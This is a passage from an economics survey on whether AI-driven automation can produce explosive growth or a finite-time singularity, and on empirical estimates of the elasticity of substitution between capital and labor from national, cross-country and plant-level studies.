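The set of tasks that machines can do has grown for at least two centuries, and Aghion and colleagues ask what happens if it keeps growing but never includes every task. In their model, when tasks are complements, automation works like an improvement in labor, because capital is spread over more tasks, with less in each, while people concentrate in the tasks that remain.

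In one case, machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining human tasks each year. Output then grows in the long run at

m/(1 − σ).

With σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives steady growth of 2 percent a year. If people also save 21 percent of income and capital wears out at 5 percent a year, capital's share of income settles at one-third. Workers get the other two-thirds, even though the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero, because their tasks are essential and the automated ones are cheap.

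This balance fails if tasks become automatable faster than saving can supply the capital to do them. With the same numbers, at m = 8 percent, capital's share of income reaches 100 percent. People go back to some of the tasks that machines could do, and become perfect substitutes for machines at the margin. Growth is then 16 percent a year, the saving rate minus depreciation, and faster automation cannot raise it. Growth would accelerate only if the machines also got better.

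In another case, general technology improves by 2 percent a year, and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant. The growth rate is

g_Y = g_A + b·g_K.

Capital growth is weighted by the share of tasks that machines can do, not by capital's share of income, so the weight rises over time even though capital's share does not. If capital grew as fast as output, growth would be 4 percent with half of tasks automated and 20 percent with nine-tenths. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth rises at an increasing rate for 150 years while capital's share stays constant. They call the required pace of automation a knife-edge condition, so the simulation is not a forecast, but it shows that a stable capital share does not by itself rule out accelerating growth.

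People also invent new tasks, and if new human tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share need not rise. Aghion and colleagues mention this as one explanation for the stable growth and income shares of the twentieth century. Trammell and Korinek doubt that it can go on forever. They argue that human abilities are finite, and that machines that matched all of them could also do any new task a person could. This argument is convincing for such machines, but it leaves open when they will arrive and what they will cost.

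### Automation prompted by rising wages

Robots that can do everything need not become cheaper for firms to start using them. Ordinary growth raises wages, and at some point even an expensive robot costs less than a worker. Trammell and Korinek model this with equipment and labor whose elasticity of substitution is one. Firms can turn capital into equipment or into robots that do all human work. If P is the price of a robot that replaces one worker and α is equipment's share of income, firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds

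P·α/(1 − α).

Erdil and Besiroglu use US figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. With α at one-third, a $1 million robot would be worth building once capital per worker reached $500,000. That is about eight years away if capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year. At the same growth rate, a $10 million robot would be worth building in about 123 years. Both estimates assume that the robots last as long as other equipment and cost nothing extra to run.

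Past this point, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, and growth accelerates as long as general technology keeps improving. Data from before the switch would show an elasticity of one and no sign of explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth using. This holds only if ordinary growth continues long enough, which is more than a century in the $10 million case.

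### Machines that replace workers only in making machines

Capital can also reproduce itself without replacing people in every sector. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, machines build machines without labor, but consumer goods still require it. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in making consumer goods is exactly one, so consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital, where α is capital's share of income in that sector. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year and α is one-third, consumption grows by 10 percent.

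Labor's share of income from consumer goods stays constant throughout. If each machine also builds more machines per year than the last generation did, growth in both capital and consumption accelerates. If the elasticity in consumer goods were below one, however, labor would limit consumption no matter how many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. It is still of practical interest because the elasticity in the factories that make capital goods, a narrow part of the economy, could matter more for growth than the aggregate elasticity.

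### Research feedback

All of these models treat the pace of technology as given. If AI speeds up research, better technology can raise output, pay for more research and produce still better technology. A common way to write this is

g_A ∝ A^(−β) · R^λ,

where R is research effort. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress.

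Suppose that capital replaces researchers but production still needs workers. The capital stock grows with output, which is proportional to A for a constant workforce, so research effort rises in proportion to A and

g_A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Growth explodes only if λ is greater than β. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β is about one-third for the whole economy, which is below the required threshold of one. At that ratio, automating research alone would raise long-run growth in technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. The ratio may be much higher for particular technologies. The same research implies about 5 for semiconductors if other industries contributed nothing to their progress.

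The condition gets weaker when capital also does part of the work in production. Let the production function be Cobb–Douglas with capital exponent α, so σ is one, and let ξ be the exponent on capital in the research equation. Capital then grows with A^(1/(1 − α)), and

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β).

The model has a finite-time singularity if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β, even though none of its elasticities is above one. If capital does all research and λ/β is one-third, the condition is that capital's exponent in production exceeds two-thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu find a nearly identical minimum of 0.68.

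If σ in production is also above one, any positive contribution of capital to research is enough to turn Nordhaus's explosive growth into a finite-time singularity. Land prevents this less easily than it prevented acceleration before. With a land share of 5 percent and the same value of λ/β, a singularity requires a capital share in research of only about 15 percent.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere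 produce a singularity within six years. The result still holds when some tasks need people, provided automation advances fast enough.

The required speed depends on the task elasticity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the condition for AI research when the number of human researchers and the stock of computers are fixed. In the model, AI can do a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. When AI technology A improves by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent, and the work AI gets out of each computer rises by η percent.

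The ceiling from the task model applies here too. If human-only tasks make up a share A^(−μ), then even unlimited computing could raise research effort only in proportion to

A^(μ/(1 − σ)).

The supply of AI labor, meanwhile, rises in proportion to A^η. Research effort eventually follows whichever grows more slowly, so AI progress explodes only if

λη > β and λμ/(1 − σ) > β.

This model can produce a finite-time singularity in AI technology even though its task elasticity is below one. A low σ makes the second inequality harder to satisfy but does not rule it out. If λ = β and μ = 0.6, for example, μ/(1 − σ) is 1.2 at σ = 0.5, so the inequality holds, but only 0.75 at σ = 0.2, so it fails. Fast automation cannot make up for a slow rise in η-type efficiency, because it spreads the same computers over more tasks.

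The weak point is the assumption that the human-only share keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate. If 1 percent of research tasks always needed people, research effort could never exceed a fixed ceiling, and progress would eventually slow. At σ = 0.5 that ceiling is 10,000 times what the human researchers could do alone, so a long burst of rapid progress could still come first. Tadepalli also counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing needed for experiments and for training new systems, either of which could become the bottleneck.

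Research may also be hard to divide among many researchers, because some steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, let more people or AI systems work usefully at once. If such tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied which case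 applies.

### Falling wages and runaway growth have different thresholds

A nested production function shows why an elasticity high enough for explosive growth may still be too low for AI to reduce wages. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, combines labor L with AI capital M, and then combines the result with physical capital K:

Y = K^α · [L^ρ + (φM)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

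Here φ is the productivity of AI capital, α is physical capital's share of income, and σ is the elasticity between labor and AI. The elasticity between physical capital and the labor–AI combination is one.

If physical capital and hours worked stay constant, additional AI lowers the wage only when ρ is greater than 1 − α, or equivalently when

σ > 1/α.

With a physical capital share of 33 percent, this threshold is about 3. More AI makes each worker easier to replace, but it also makes the combination of labor and AI more abundant, which raises total output and the return to physical capital. Below the threshold, output rises enough to raise wages. Trammell and Korinek's land model has the same form, and with a land share of 5 percent its threshold is 20.

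Yango studies temporary changes in AI productivity, so the paper does not give a threshold for runaway growth, but one follows from the same function. Suppose φ rises at a constant rate h and people invest fixed fractions of output in both kinds of capital. If σ is above one, the bracketed term eventually grows in line with φM. Output per unit of capital then rises without limit, in proportion to φ^(1 − α), so growth is explosive. If σ is below one, labor puts an upper limit on the bracketed term and growth ends. The threshold is therefore one, and for σ between 1 and 3, growth explodes while AI raises wages.

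Above 3, the result for wages depends on whether physical capital can grow. Once AI does nearly all the work in the labor–AI combination and both kinds of capital grow at a rate g, wages grow at

(1 − ρ)g + (1 − α − ρ)h.

With σ = 5, α at one-third and h at 10 percent, wages fall while g is below about 6.7 percent and rise once g exceeds it. Since g increases without limit, wages eventually rise at any finite σ. But if AI and labor are perfect substitutes, wages fall by about 3.3 percent a year even as growth explodes.

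If K is land, which is in fixed supply, growth settles at (1 − α)h/α, or 20 percent a year with these numbers, and never becomes explosive. Wages still fall by 4 percent a year at σ = 5. Explosive growth and falling wages can each occur without the other, and a single estimate of σ is not enough to predict both.

### Conditions and outcomes

The table uses σ for whichever elasticity the model contains, and it lists finite-time singularities separately from explosive growth.

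| Model | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus: capital accumulates and A rises | σ above one between information capital and the other input | Explosive growth |
| Solow: capital accumulates and A is fixed | σ above one and s·v·α^(σ/(σ − 1)) > δ + n | Steady growth in output per worker; none in the long run if the condition fails |
| Land with an elasticity of one | Machines replace workers; general technology improves at rate g_A | Steady growth at g_A/(1 − ᾱ) |
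| Land as a gross complement | Nobody improves the use of land | Output reaches a ceiling |
| Tasks, with a fixed share automated | Task elasticity below one and no other progress | Output reaches a ceiling |
| Tasks, with a fraction m of the remainder automated each year | Task elasticity below one, capital keeps up and no other progress | Steady growth at m/(1 − σ), with a lasting share of income for workers |
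| All tasks automated | Saving exceeds depreciation; any task elasticity | Steady growth if machines stay the same, explosive if they keep improving |
| Automation prompted by wages | Capital per worker exceeds P·α/(1 − α) and technology keeps improving | Explosive growth, even if robots get no cheaper |
| Machines that build machines, with labor needed for consumer goods | Elasticity of one in consumer goods | Consumption grows at α times the rate of capital; explosive if machines keep improving |
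| Cobb–Douglas production with research feedback | ξ/(1 − α) > β | Finite-time singularity |
| Tadepalli: AI research with fixed computers and staff | λη > β and λμ/(1 − σ) > β, with task elasticity below one | Finite-time singularity in AI technology |
| Yango's function, with AI improving and both kinds of capital accumulating | σ above one between labor and AI | Explosive growth; wages eventually rise unless AI and labor are perfect substitutes |
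| Yango's function, with physical capital fixed | σ above 1/α | More AI lowers wages |

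## Economy-wide estimates of substitution between capital and labor

Nordhaus's condition concerns substitution between information capital and everything else, but economists have mostly studied substitution between all capital and all labor. The main estimates of this aggregate elasticity from national data range from about 0.4 to 1.6, so they fall on both sides of one. Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher assumes about technical change.

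### How economists estimate it

Economists can fit the definition of σ to data on wages, w, and the rental price of capital, R, which is what it costs to use a machine for a year, including interest and wear. If technology stays the same,

growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/R.

An economist can plot ln(K/L) against ln(w/R) for each year and fit a line, whose slope is σ. The economist can also use income shares, because the share rule implies that the ratio of capital income to labor income rises by σ − 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in w/R. If wage data are poor, the economist can use output per unit of capital, which rises by σ percent when R rises by 1 percent relative to the price of output. Some researchers estimate several of these equations together with the production function and require the same σ in all of them.

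Economists observe few of the numbers in these equations directly. Most firms own their machines and pay no rent, so economists construct a rental price from interest rates, depreciation and the prices of capital goods. They also have to split the earnings of the self-employed into wages and profit. For example, Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, counts two-thirds of proprietors' income as wages.

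### One history, many elasticities

In 1978, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that, even with better data, economists cannot determine σ from a single economy's record of output, inputs and prices unless they already know something about technical change. They wrote that the same record could come from a production function "having an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points" (quoted in Stewart and Li, 2018, *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*).

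"Bias" here means that technology improves one input faster than the other. In the notation of the earlier sections, A stands for capital-augmenting technology and B for labor-augmenting technology. Writing g for growth rates, the CES function gives

g(K/L) = σ·g(w/R) + (1 − σ)·(g_B − g_A).

Suppose capital per worker grows by 2.5 percent a year, and wages rise by 2 percent relative to the rental price. Capital income then grows half a percentage point faster than labor income. If technical change has no bias, σ must be 2.5/2, or 1.25. But σ = 0.5 fits equally well if B improves 3 percentage points a year faster than A. Substitution then accounts for 1 point of the growth in capital per worker (0.5 × 2), and technical change accounts for the other 1.5 points (0.5 × 3).

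The table gives four pairs of σ and bias that fit this history perfectly. The last column shows what each pair implies about the future if AI suddenly makes A grow 10 percentage points a year faster. In this scenario, capital earns a third of income when the acceleration begins, and capital per worker keeps growing at 2.5 percent.

| σ | How much faster B grows than A | Capital's share of income 30 years after A speeds up |
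|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 points a year | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 22% |
| 1.25 | 0 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 72% |

Even with perfect historical data, an economist therefore could not tell whether most of the economy's income or almost none of it would eventually go to capital as machines improve. The data rule out only σ = 1, which would have kept income shares constant.

Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare estimating the elasticity of substitution to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone. If both demand and supply have shifted, the points trace out neither curve. Economists can solve this by finding an event that changed the relative supply of capital and labor but was unrelated to technology. Such events are rare for whole economies, which is one reason some economists start from individual plants instead.

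### Assuming a pattern of technical change

Most researchers who use national data get around the problem by assuming a pattern for technical change. The simplest assumption is that A and B grow at the same rate. Ernst Berndt assumed this in a 1976 study of US manufacturing and estimated a σ close to one. Economists often cite his study as support for the Cobb–Douglas function.

Antràs showed that assuming technical change has no bias toward capital or labor almost guarantees an estimated elasticity close to one. Income shares in the United States were nearly constant for decades after the Second World War, although capital per worker rose steadily. Only an elasticity of one fits both facts unless technical change is biased, in which case many values fit.

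Antràs used data on the US private sector from 1948 to 1998. He first followed Berndt's approach and also found a σ of about one. He then let A and B grow at different constant rates by adding a time trend to each equation. His six equations gave values between 0.55 and 0.95 with ordinary regression and between 0.68 and 0.89 with an instrumental-variable method. He concluded that the typical estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

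These figures are less secure than they look. When Antràs added past values of the variables, to guard against spurious correlation between series that all drift upward, the six estimates ranged from 0.31 to 1.52. The time trend is also a problem. Wages and capital per worker both climb fairly smoothly, so the trend can account for most of their long-run rise, leaving only the fluctuations around it to determine σ. Grossman and Oberfield point out that firms adjust more fully to a lasting change in prices than to a temporary one, so these estimates may be too low for the long run. They add that nobody can test the assumption of a constant bias without already knowing σ.

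Estimating the equations together helps somewhat. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) simulated data with a known σ and recovered it more reliably from a joint system than from single equations.

*Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, by the same economists (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2012), tested how wrong assumptions about technical change affect estimates of σ. It simulated 50-year histories 5,000 times for each set of parameters and estimated σ under various assumptions. When the true σ was 0.5, the median estimates ranged from 0.52 to 1.07. When it was 1.3, they ranged from 0.85 to 1.53. A wrong assumption can thus put the estimate on the wrong side of one, whether the true σ is above or below it.

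Their preferred version, estimated on United States data from 1952 to 2009, lets A and B grow at separate constant rates. It gives a σ between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the statistical method, with labor-augmenting progress of about 2 percent a year and capital-augmenting progress of about 0.4 percent. When they instead required A and B to grow at the same rate, or allowed only A to grow, their estimate of σ was indistinguishable from one.

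The joint method does not always produce a clear answer. Stewart and Li applied the version from Klump, McAdam and Willman's *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US* (2004) to Canadian data from 1961 to 2012. Four values of σ (0.92, 1.03, 1.18 and 2.2) fit the data almost equally well, with 2.2 fitting slightly better than the others. When Stewart and Li fixed one parameter at its average in the data, which was almost identical to their earlier estimate of it, the best-fitting σ fell from 2.2 to 1.03. They had expected Canada's data to suit the method especially well, because a single statistical agency had compiled them using consistent definitions.

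### Slow movements and separate sectors

Another approach is to discard short-run fluctuations and keep only the slow movements in prices and inputs. Chirinko and Mallick (2017) do this for a panel of many industries over many years in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*. Grossman and Oberfield cite an estimate of about 0.4 from Chirinko and Mallick's work with slow movements and consider it free of the short-run problem.

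This result is evidence that σ can be low even when firms have had years to adjust. But it only covers substitution within industries. When capital gets cheaper, industries that use a lot of it can cut their prices and win customers from other industries. This shift raises the economy's ratio of capital to labor even if no industry changes its methods, so σ for the whole economy may be higher than 0.4.

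Industry data can also be too noisy to show whether σ differs from one. Balistreri, McDaniel and Wong (2002) estimated σ for 28 industries that together make up the US economy and could not reject a value of one for 20 of them.

Berthold Herrendorf, Christopher Herrington and Ákos Valentinyi estimated production functions for US agriculture, manufacturing and services from 1947 to 2010, assuming constant rates of technical change. They found a σ below one for the economy as a whole. Jerbashian (2022), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, reports that, in their data, σ is below one for 1947 to 1980 but above one for 1981 to 2010, the computer era.

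One would expect this result if computers replace labor more easily than older machines do. But the result depends on the starting year. The estimate of σ is above one when the sample starts in 1981 or 1985, but not when it starts in 1980 or from 1982 to 1984. A real change in the economy should not disappear when the sample starts a year later, so the split is at most weak evidence of such a change.

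### Falling investment prices across countries

The best-known estimate above one comes from a comparison of countries in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013). The paper uses data on 59 countries with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012. Labor's share of corporate income fell about 5 percentage points worldwide, and investment goods became about 25 percent cheaper relative to consumer goods. Karabarbounis and Neiman tested whether labor's share fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster.

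The labor share fell more in countries where the price of investment goods fell more, and the slope of this relationship implied a σ of about 1.25. The estimate does not use the worldwide trend. If the labor share had fallen everywhere by an amount unrelated to local investment prices, the method would have given a σ of one.

The size of the effect is easy to check. With capital's share of income at 40 percent, a price fall of 25 percent and a σ of 1.25, the labor share falls by roughly

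0.40 × (1.25 − 1) × 25 = 2.5 percentage points,

or half of the observed decline.

Karabarbounis and Neiman tested several objections to their estimate of σ. Rising markups, the gap between prices and costs, also reduce labor's share, but allowing for them barely changed the estimate. Controlling for workers' skills gave an average of 1.26. Capital-augmenting progress might have been faster where the prices of investment goods fell most, but by their calculations this would lower the estimate only to 1.20.

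Their formula for this last bias implies that a true σ below one could produce an estimate of 1.25 only if capital-augmenting progress were slower where the price of investment goods fell faster. Each extra 1 percent fall in the price would have to go with more than 1 percent less progress, which seems unlikely.

Automation is a more serious problem, because it raises the weight on capital in the CES function, and the formula accounts only for A. If the countries where equipment prices fell fastest also automated the most tasks, automation would have lowered their labor shares, and the regression would still yield a high σ. Grossman and Oberfield make the related criticism that many proposed explanations for labor's falling share do not fit the forms of technical change that Karabarbounis and Neiman allow.

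The estimate also depends on the data. Karabarbounis and Neiman prefer the corporate sector, where statisticians do not have to guess how much of an owner's income is wages. With labor shares for entire economies, the relationship is not statistically significant. This may be because the economy-wide data are worse, as they argue, but the case for 1.25 then depends on data from corporations, which produce about 60 percent of output.

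Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, also challenge Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate, which assumes that the rental price of capital moves in line with the price of investment goods over the long run. But the rental price also depends on interest rates, which can keep changing long after investment prices have stopped falling.

When machines get cheaper, people invest more and postpone some consumption. While consumption is growing quickly, real interest rates are high and hold up the rental price of machines. As consumption growth slows, interest rates fall, and the rental price keeps falling. If the true σ is above one, an economist who tracks only investment prices would see the labor share decline while those prices hardly change, and would overestimate σ.

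Glover and Short include consumption growth as a stand-in for the interest rate. Their estimates of the elasticity average 0.973 and are mostly indistinguishable from one. With an elasticity of 0.973, cheaper investment goods would have raised labor's share slightly.

In this type of study, random errors in the price data bias estimates of σ toward one, whatever its true value. This happens because the regression slope measures σ − 1, and the errors pull that slope toward zero. Glover and Short tried to limit this bias, for example by making separate estimates for countries with better statistics, which gave similar results. They expect that perfect data would push most of their estimates further below one.

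The cross-country evidence thus gives only weak support for an aggregate σ above one, but it does not firmly establish a value below one. Labor's share continues to decline, and in 2022 the US share was the lowest since the Great Depression (Karabarbounis 2023, *Perspectives on the Labor Share*). We cannot infer from this decline whether σ is above or below one, because labor's share in the numerical example above falls just as fast with a σ of 0.5 as with a σ of 2.

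### Piketty, housing and depreciation

Thomas Piketty argued for a high elasticity in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). He expects slower economic growth to raise the value of capital relative to income. Whether capital's share of income then rises depends on how far the return on capital falls, because

capital's share = rate of return × (capital/income).

Suppose capital is worth four years of income and earns 5 percent, so it receives 20 percent of income. If capital grows to six years of income and the return falls to 3.8 percent, its share rises to about 23 percent. The capital–income ratio has risen by half while the return has fallen by about a quarter, which implies a σ of about 1.5. Oberfield and Raval give Piketty's range for σ as 1.3 to 1.6.

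One of Matthew Rognlie's objections, in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), is that Piketty's reasoning assumes a constant real price of capital. If houses become more expensive, the measured value of capital rises even though nobody has built anything. The economy has not substituted capital for labor, so the increase is little evidence about σ. In *Deciphering the fall and rise in the net capital share* (2015), Rognlie found that the long-term rise in capital's share of net income in large rich countries came entirely from housing. Outside housing, the recent increase only reversed an earlier fall.

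His other objection concerns depreciation. Most estimates of σ are gross, meaning that they count all of capital's income, including what owners spend on replacing worn-out machines. Piketty's theory concerns income after that expense, and so needs a net elasticity. The production function itself links the two:

σ_net = σ_gross × (capital's net share / capital's gross share).

Capital's net share is its income after depreciation divided by total income after depreciation. This share is always smaller than the gross share, so the net elasticity is always lower than the gross elasticity.

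For example, suppose capital is worth three years of output, earns a third of gross income and wears out at 5 percent a year. Depreciation then equals 15 percent of output, which leaves capital with net income of 18.3 percent of output, or 21.6 percent of all net income. The net elasticity is then about 65 percent of the gross one. Karabarbounis and Neiman's gross estimate of 1.25 becomes a net elasticity of 0.81. Piketty's net elasticities of 1.3 to 1.6 would require gross elasticities of 2.0 to 2.5, far above most estimates.

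Karabarbounis and Neiman replied that gross and net labor shares move in the same direction when new technology makes capital cheaper. Nick Bunker, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014), summarized their reply as arguing that gross and net elasticities lie on the same side of one.

This is compatible with Rognlie's argument because the two concern different events. Rognlie considers an economy that accumulates more machines at an unchanged price. Each additional machine earns less than the last but costs just as much to replace, so depreciation takes a growing fraction of capital's income. Karabarbounis and Neiman consider a fall in the price of machines, which also makes them cheaper to replace, so depreciation takes the same fraction as before. In the example, if cheaper machines raise capital's gross share from 33 to 36 percent, its net share rises from 21.6 to 23.6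 percent.

Growth models like Nordhaus's require the gross elasticity because their production function describes output before depreciation. They subtract depreciation separately in the equation for capital growth, so using a net elasticity would count it twice.

The difference is especially large for computers, because they go out of date quickly. Suppose information capital earns 5 percent of gross income, depreciates by 30 percent a year and returns 5 percent after depreciation. Its net elasticity is then 15 percent of its gross elasticity, so a gross σ of 2 corresponds to a net σ of 0.3. Growth in Nordhaus's model would still become explosive. As the machines improved, their earnings would far exceed depreciation, and the net elasticity would rise toward 2. Rognlie's point is therefore a strong criticism of Piketty, but not a reason to doubt that growth can accelerate.

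### What the aggregate elasticity says about information capital

An aggregate σ is roughly an average over many kinds of capital. If all capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the use of each kind rises by some percentage relative to labor. The aggregate σ is the average of these percentages, weighted by each kind's share of capital income. If information capital earns 5 percent of national income and other capital earns 30 percent, information capital has a weight of one-seventh.

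| σ of information capital against labor | σ of other capital against labor | Aggregate σ today | Aggregate σ if information capital earned half of all capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Both rows give an aggregate σ of 0.89 today, well within the range of published estimates, so even a perfect measurement of the aggregate could not distinguish the two economies. Estimates for other capital would narrow the possibilities, but because of the weights, an error of 0.1 in the σ of other capital shifts the implied σ of information capital by 0.6.

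The aggregate elasticity also doesn't measure how easily computing replaces the other capital in Nordhaus's conventional input. Grossman and Oberfield similarly point out that an elasticity between all capital and all labor doesn't help predict what happens when robots get cheaper relative to buildings.

If σ is higher for information capital than for other capital, the aggregate σ should rise as information capital takes a larger share of capital income. Jerbashian's figures allow a rough test. For all capital against labor, using data from the late 1990s to 2018 or 2019, he estimates a σ of 0.69 in Britain, 0.82 in Spain, 0.89 in Japan, 0.92 in the United States and 0.98 in Germany. These estimates are almost unrelated to the share of information technology and intellectual property in each country's capital. Yet when he separates those assets in the same data, he finds that they are gross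 substitutes for labor in all five countries. Five countries are too few for the missing correlation to be strong evidence, but it shows how little of computing's effect is visible in an aggregate estimate.

The aggregate elasticity is more informative about an AI that improves capital in general, such as one that can operate vehicles, factory equipment and laboratories. The improving input would then make up a third of the economy or more, and the growth condition would apply to roughly the same two inputs that these studies measure. Most of their estimates would then imply that improving capital alone could raise output only up to a ceiling, though perhaps a very high one. But the estimates come from economies in which vehicles needed drivers and laboratories needed scientists, and an AI that removed those needs would change the elasticity.

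## Plant-level studies and reviews of the whole literature

Some economists avoid the problems of national data by studying individual factories, or "plants". A single plant has little effect on local wages. If wages differ between towns for reasons unrelated to factory technology, such as the weather, comparing the two towns' plants shows how firms substitute capital for labor when labor costs more.

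### Comparing plants across local labor markets

In *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, Raval (2018) compared US plants in up to 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. He used five rounds of the Census of Manufactures, from 1987 to 2007, each with more than 180,000 plants.

Raval assumed that capital costs about the same everywhere in the country. By the share rule, if a plant faces 1 percent higher wages, its ratio of capital spending to labor spending changes by σ − 1 percent, which is a decrease if σ is below one. In 1987, this ratio was about 20 percent lower where wages were 50 percent higher. In logarithms, the ratio was 0.22 lower where wages were 0.41 higher, which implies a σ of about 0.45.

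Raval's estimates for the five censuses range from 0.29 to 0.47 with controls for industry, plant age and workers' skills. They are long-run estimates, because towns with high wages in 1990 almost always still had high wages in 2000, which gave plants time to adjust. When he estimated σ separately for 19 industries in 1987, all the values were below one, 17 of them significantly.

Wages may also be high in some towns because workers there are more productive. If productivity is higher by the same percentage as wages, a unit of effective labor costs the same as elsewhere, and plants have no reason to use less of it. Their spending ratios would then be the same in every town, and an economist would wrongly conclude that σ equals one.

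Raval therefore repeated the estimates using only wage differences that he could trace to one of three outside causes:

- **Climate and landscape.** People accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant.
- **National growth of other industries.** If hospitals expand across the country, towns with many hospitals see wages rise, and local factories have to pay more too.
- **Well-paid alternatives.** Workers can bargain for more when other local industries pay well.

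These estimates range from 0.28 to 0.57. The three causes are not perfectly independent of factory technology. Statistical tests reject independence for the climate measures in all five censuses and for each of the other causes in two, although Raval found that the departures from independence were small.

Buildings might cost more in high-wage towns because local workers construct them, so Raval also estimated σ for equipment alone. It was 0.45 in 1987 and 0.47 in 1992, almost the same as for all capital. His estimates rose to between 0.55 and 0.66 when he compared only plants of the same firm. This could be because firms pay similar wages at all their sites, in which case local wages would differ more than the wages the plants actually pay.

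Studies that use other sources of variation mostly agree. Robert Chirinko, Steven Fazzari and Andrew Meyer followed long-run changes in the cost of capital at listed US firms and found a σ of 0.40. Ulrich Doraszelski and Jordi Jaumandreu found 0.45 to 0.65 for Spanish manufacturers. The main exception is a 1995 study of equipment in US plants by Ricardo Caballero, Eduardo Engel and John Haltiwanger, whose estimates range from 0 to 2 across industries and average about 1.

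### From the plant to the economy

σ can be low in every plant without being low for the whole economy. In 1955, Hendrik Houthakker described an economy in which each plant needs fixed amounts of labor and capital per unit of output, so no plant can substitute one for the other. When wages rise, the plants that need the most labor become unprofitable and close. This raises the economy's ratio of capital to labor, even though no surviving plant has changed its methods.

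How far the ratio rises depends on how much the plants differ. Houthakker assumed that their productivities follow Pareto distributions, in which a few plants are far more productive than the rest. The economy as a whole then behaves like a Cobb–Douglas function, with a σ of exactly one, even though every plant has a σ of zero.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured the differences between plants instead of assuming a distribution. In the simplest version of their model, all plants have the same σ and stay in business. The aggregate elasticity is

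σ_agg = (1 − χ)·σ + χ·ε.

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its price rises by 1 percent relative to its competitors' prices. The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their use of capital:

χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / [α(1 − α)].

For plant i, αᵢ is capital's share of spending on capital and labor, and θᵢ is the plant's share of all such spending. α is the average capital share. If all plants use the same mix of inputs, χ is zero and the aggregate elasticity depends only on substitution within plants. If some plants use only capital and the rest use only labor, χ is one and the aggregate elasticity depends only on customers switching between plants.

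Suppose half of an industry's spending on capital and labor takes place in plants with a capital share of 15 percent, and half in plants with a share of 45 percent. The average share is 30 percent, so

χ = 0.15² / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.11.

If wages rise by 10 percent, the combined cost of capital and labor rises by about 8.5 percent in the labor-heavy plants and 5.5 percent in the capital-heavy ones. The labor-heavy plants have to raise their prices more, so they lose some customers.

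Oberfield and Raval found an average χ of 0.1 for US industries in 1987, close to the value in this example. The average elasticity of demand was 5.0. However, materials made up about half of plants' costs, so wages had less effect on prices, and the number that replaces ε in the fuller model was only 2.9. With an average plant elasticity of 0.43, the industry elasticity is

0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68.

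Adding shifts between industries brought σ for all of manufacturing to 0.72 in 1987, and by 2007 it had fallen to 0.54. Computers spread through factories in those two decades, so the decline is some evidence against the idea that computers made workers easier to replace. That evidence is weak because about half of the decline came from a lower elasticity of demand, and the plant estimates vary considerably from one census to the next.

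The simple formula leaves out plants that open or close, but Oberfield and Raval show that their main estimates already count this effect, so adding it would not raise σ as Houthakker's example might suggest. Towns with high wages have fewer labor-heavy plants, and Raval's comparison of towns includes this difference. The main estimates are therefore an upper limit, which averages 0.65 across years. To find a lower limit, Oberfield and Raval followed individual plants over time and estimated a long-run σ of 0.34 within plants. This gives a lower limit for all of manufacturing that averages 0.35.

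Grossman and Oberfield point out in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* that this approach depends more on a particular model than the alternatives do. They add that the choice of model matters little in practice, because capital shares vary little across US plants, and most versions give a σ between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Gechert and colleagues' review

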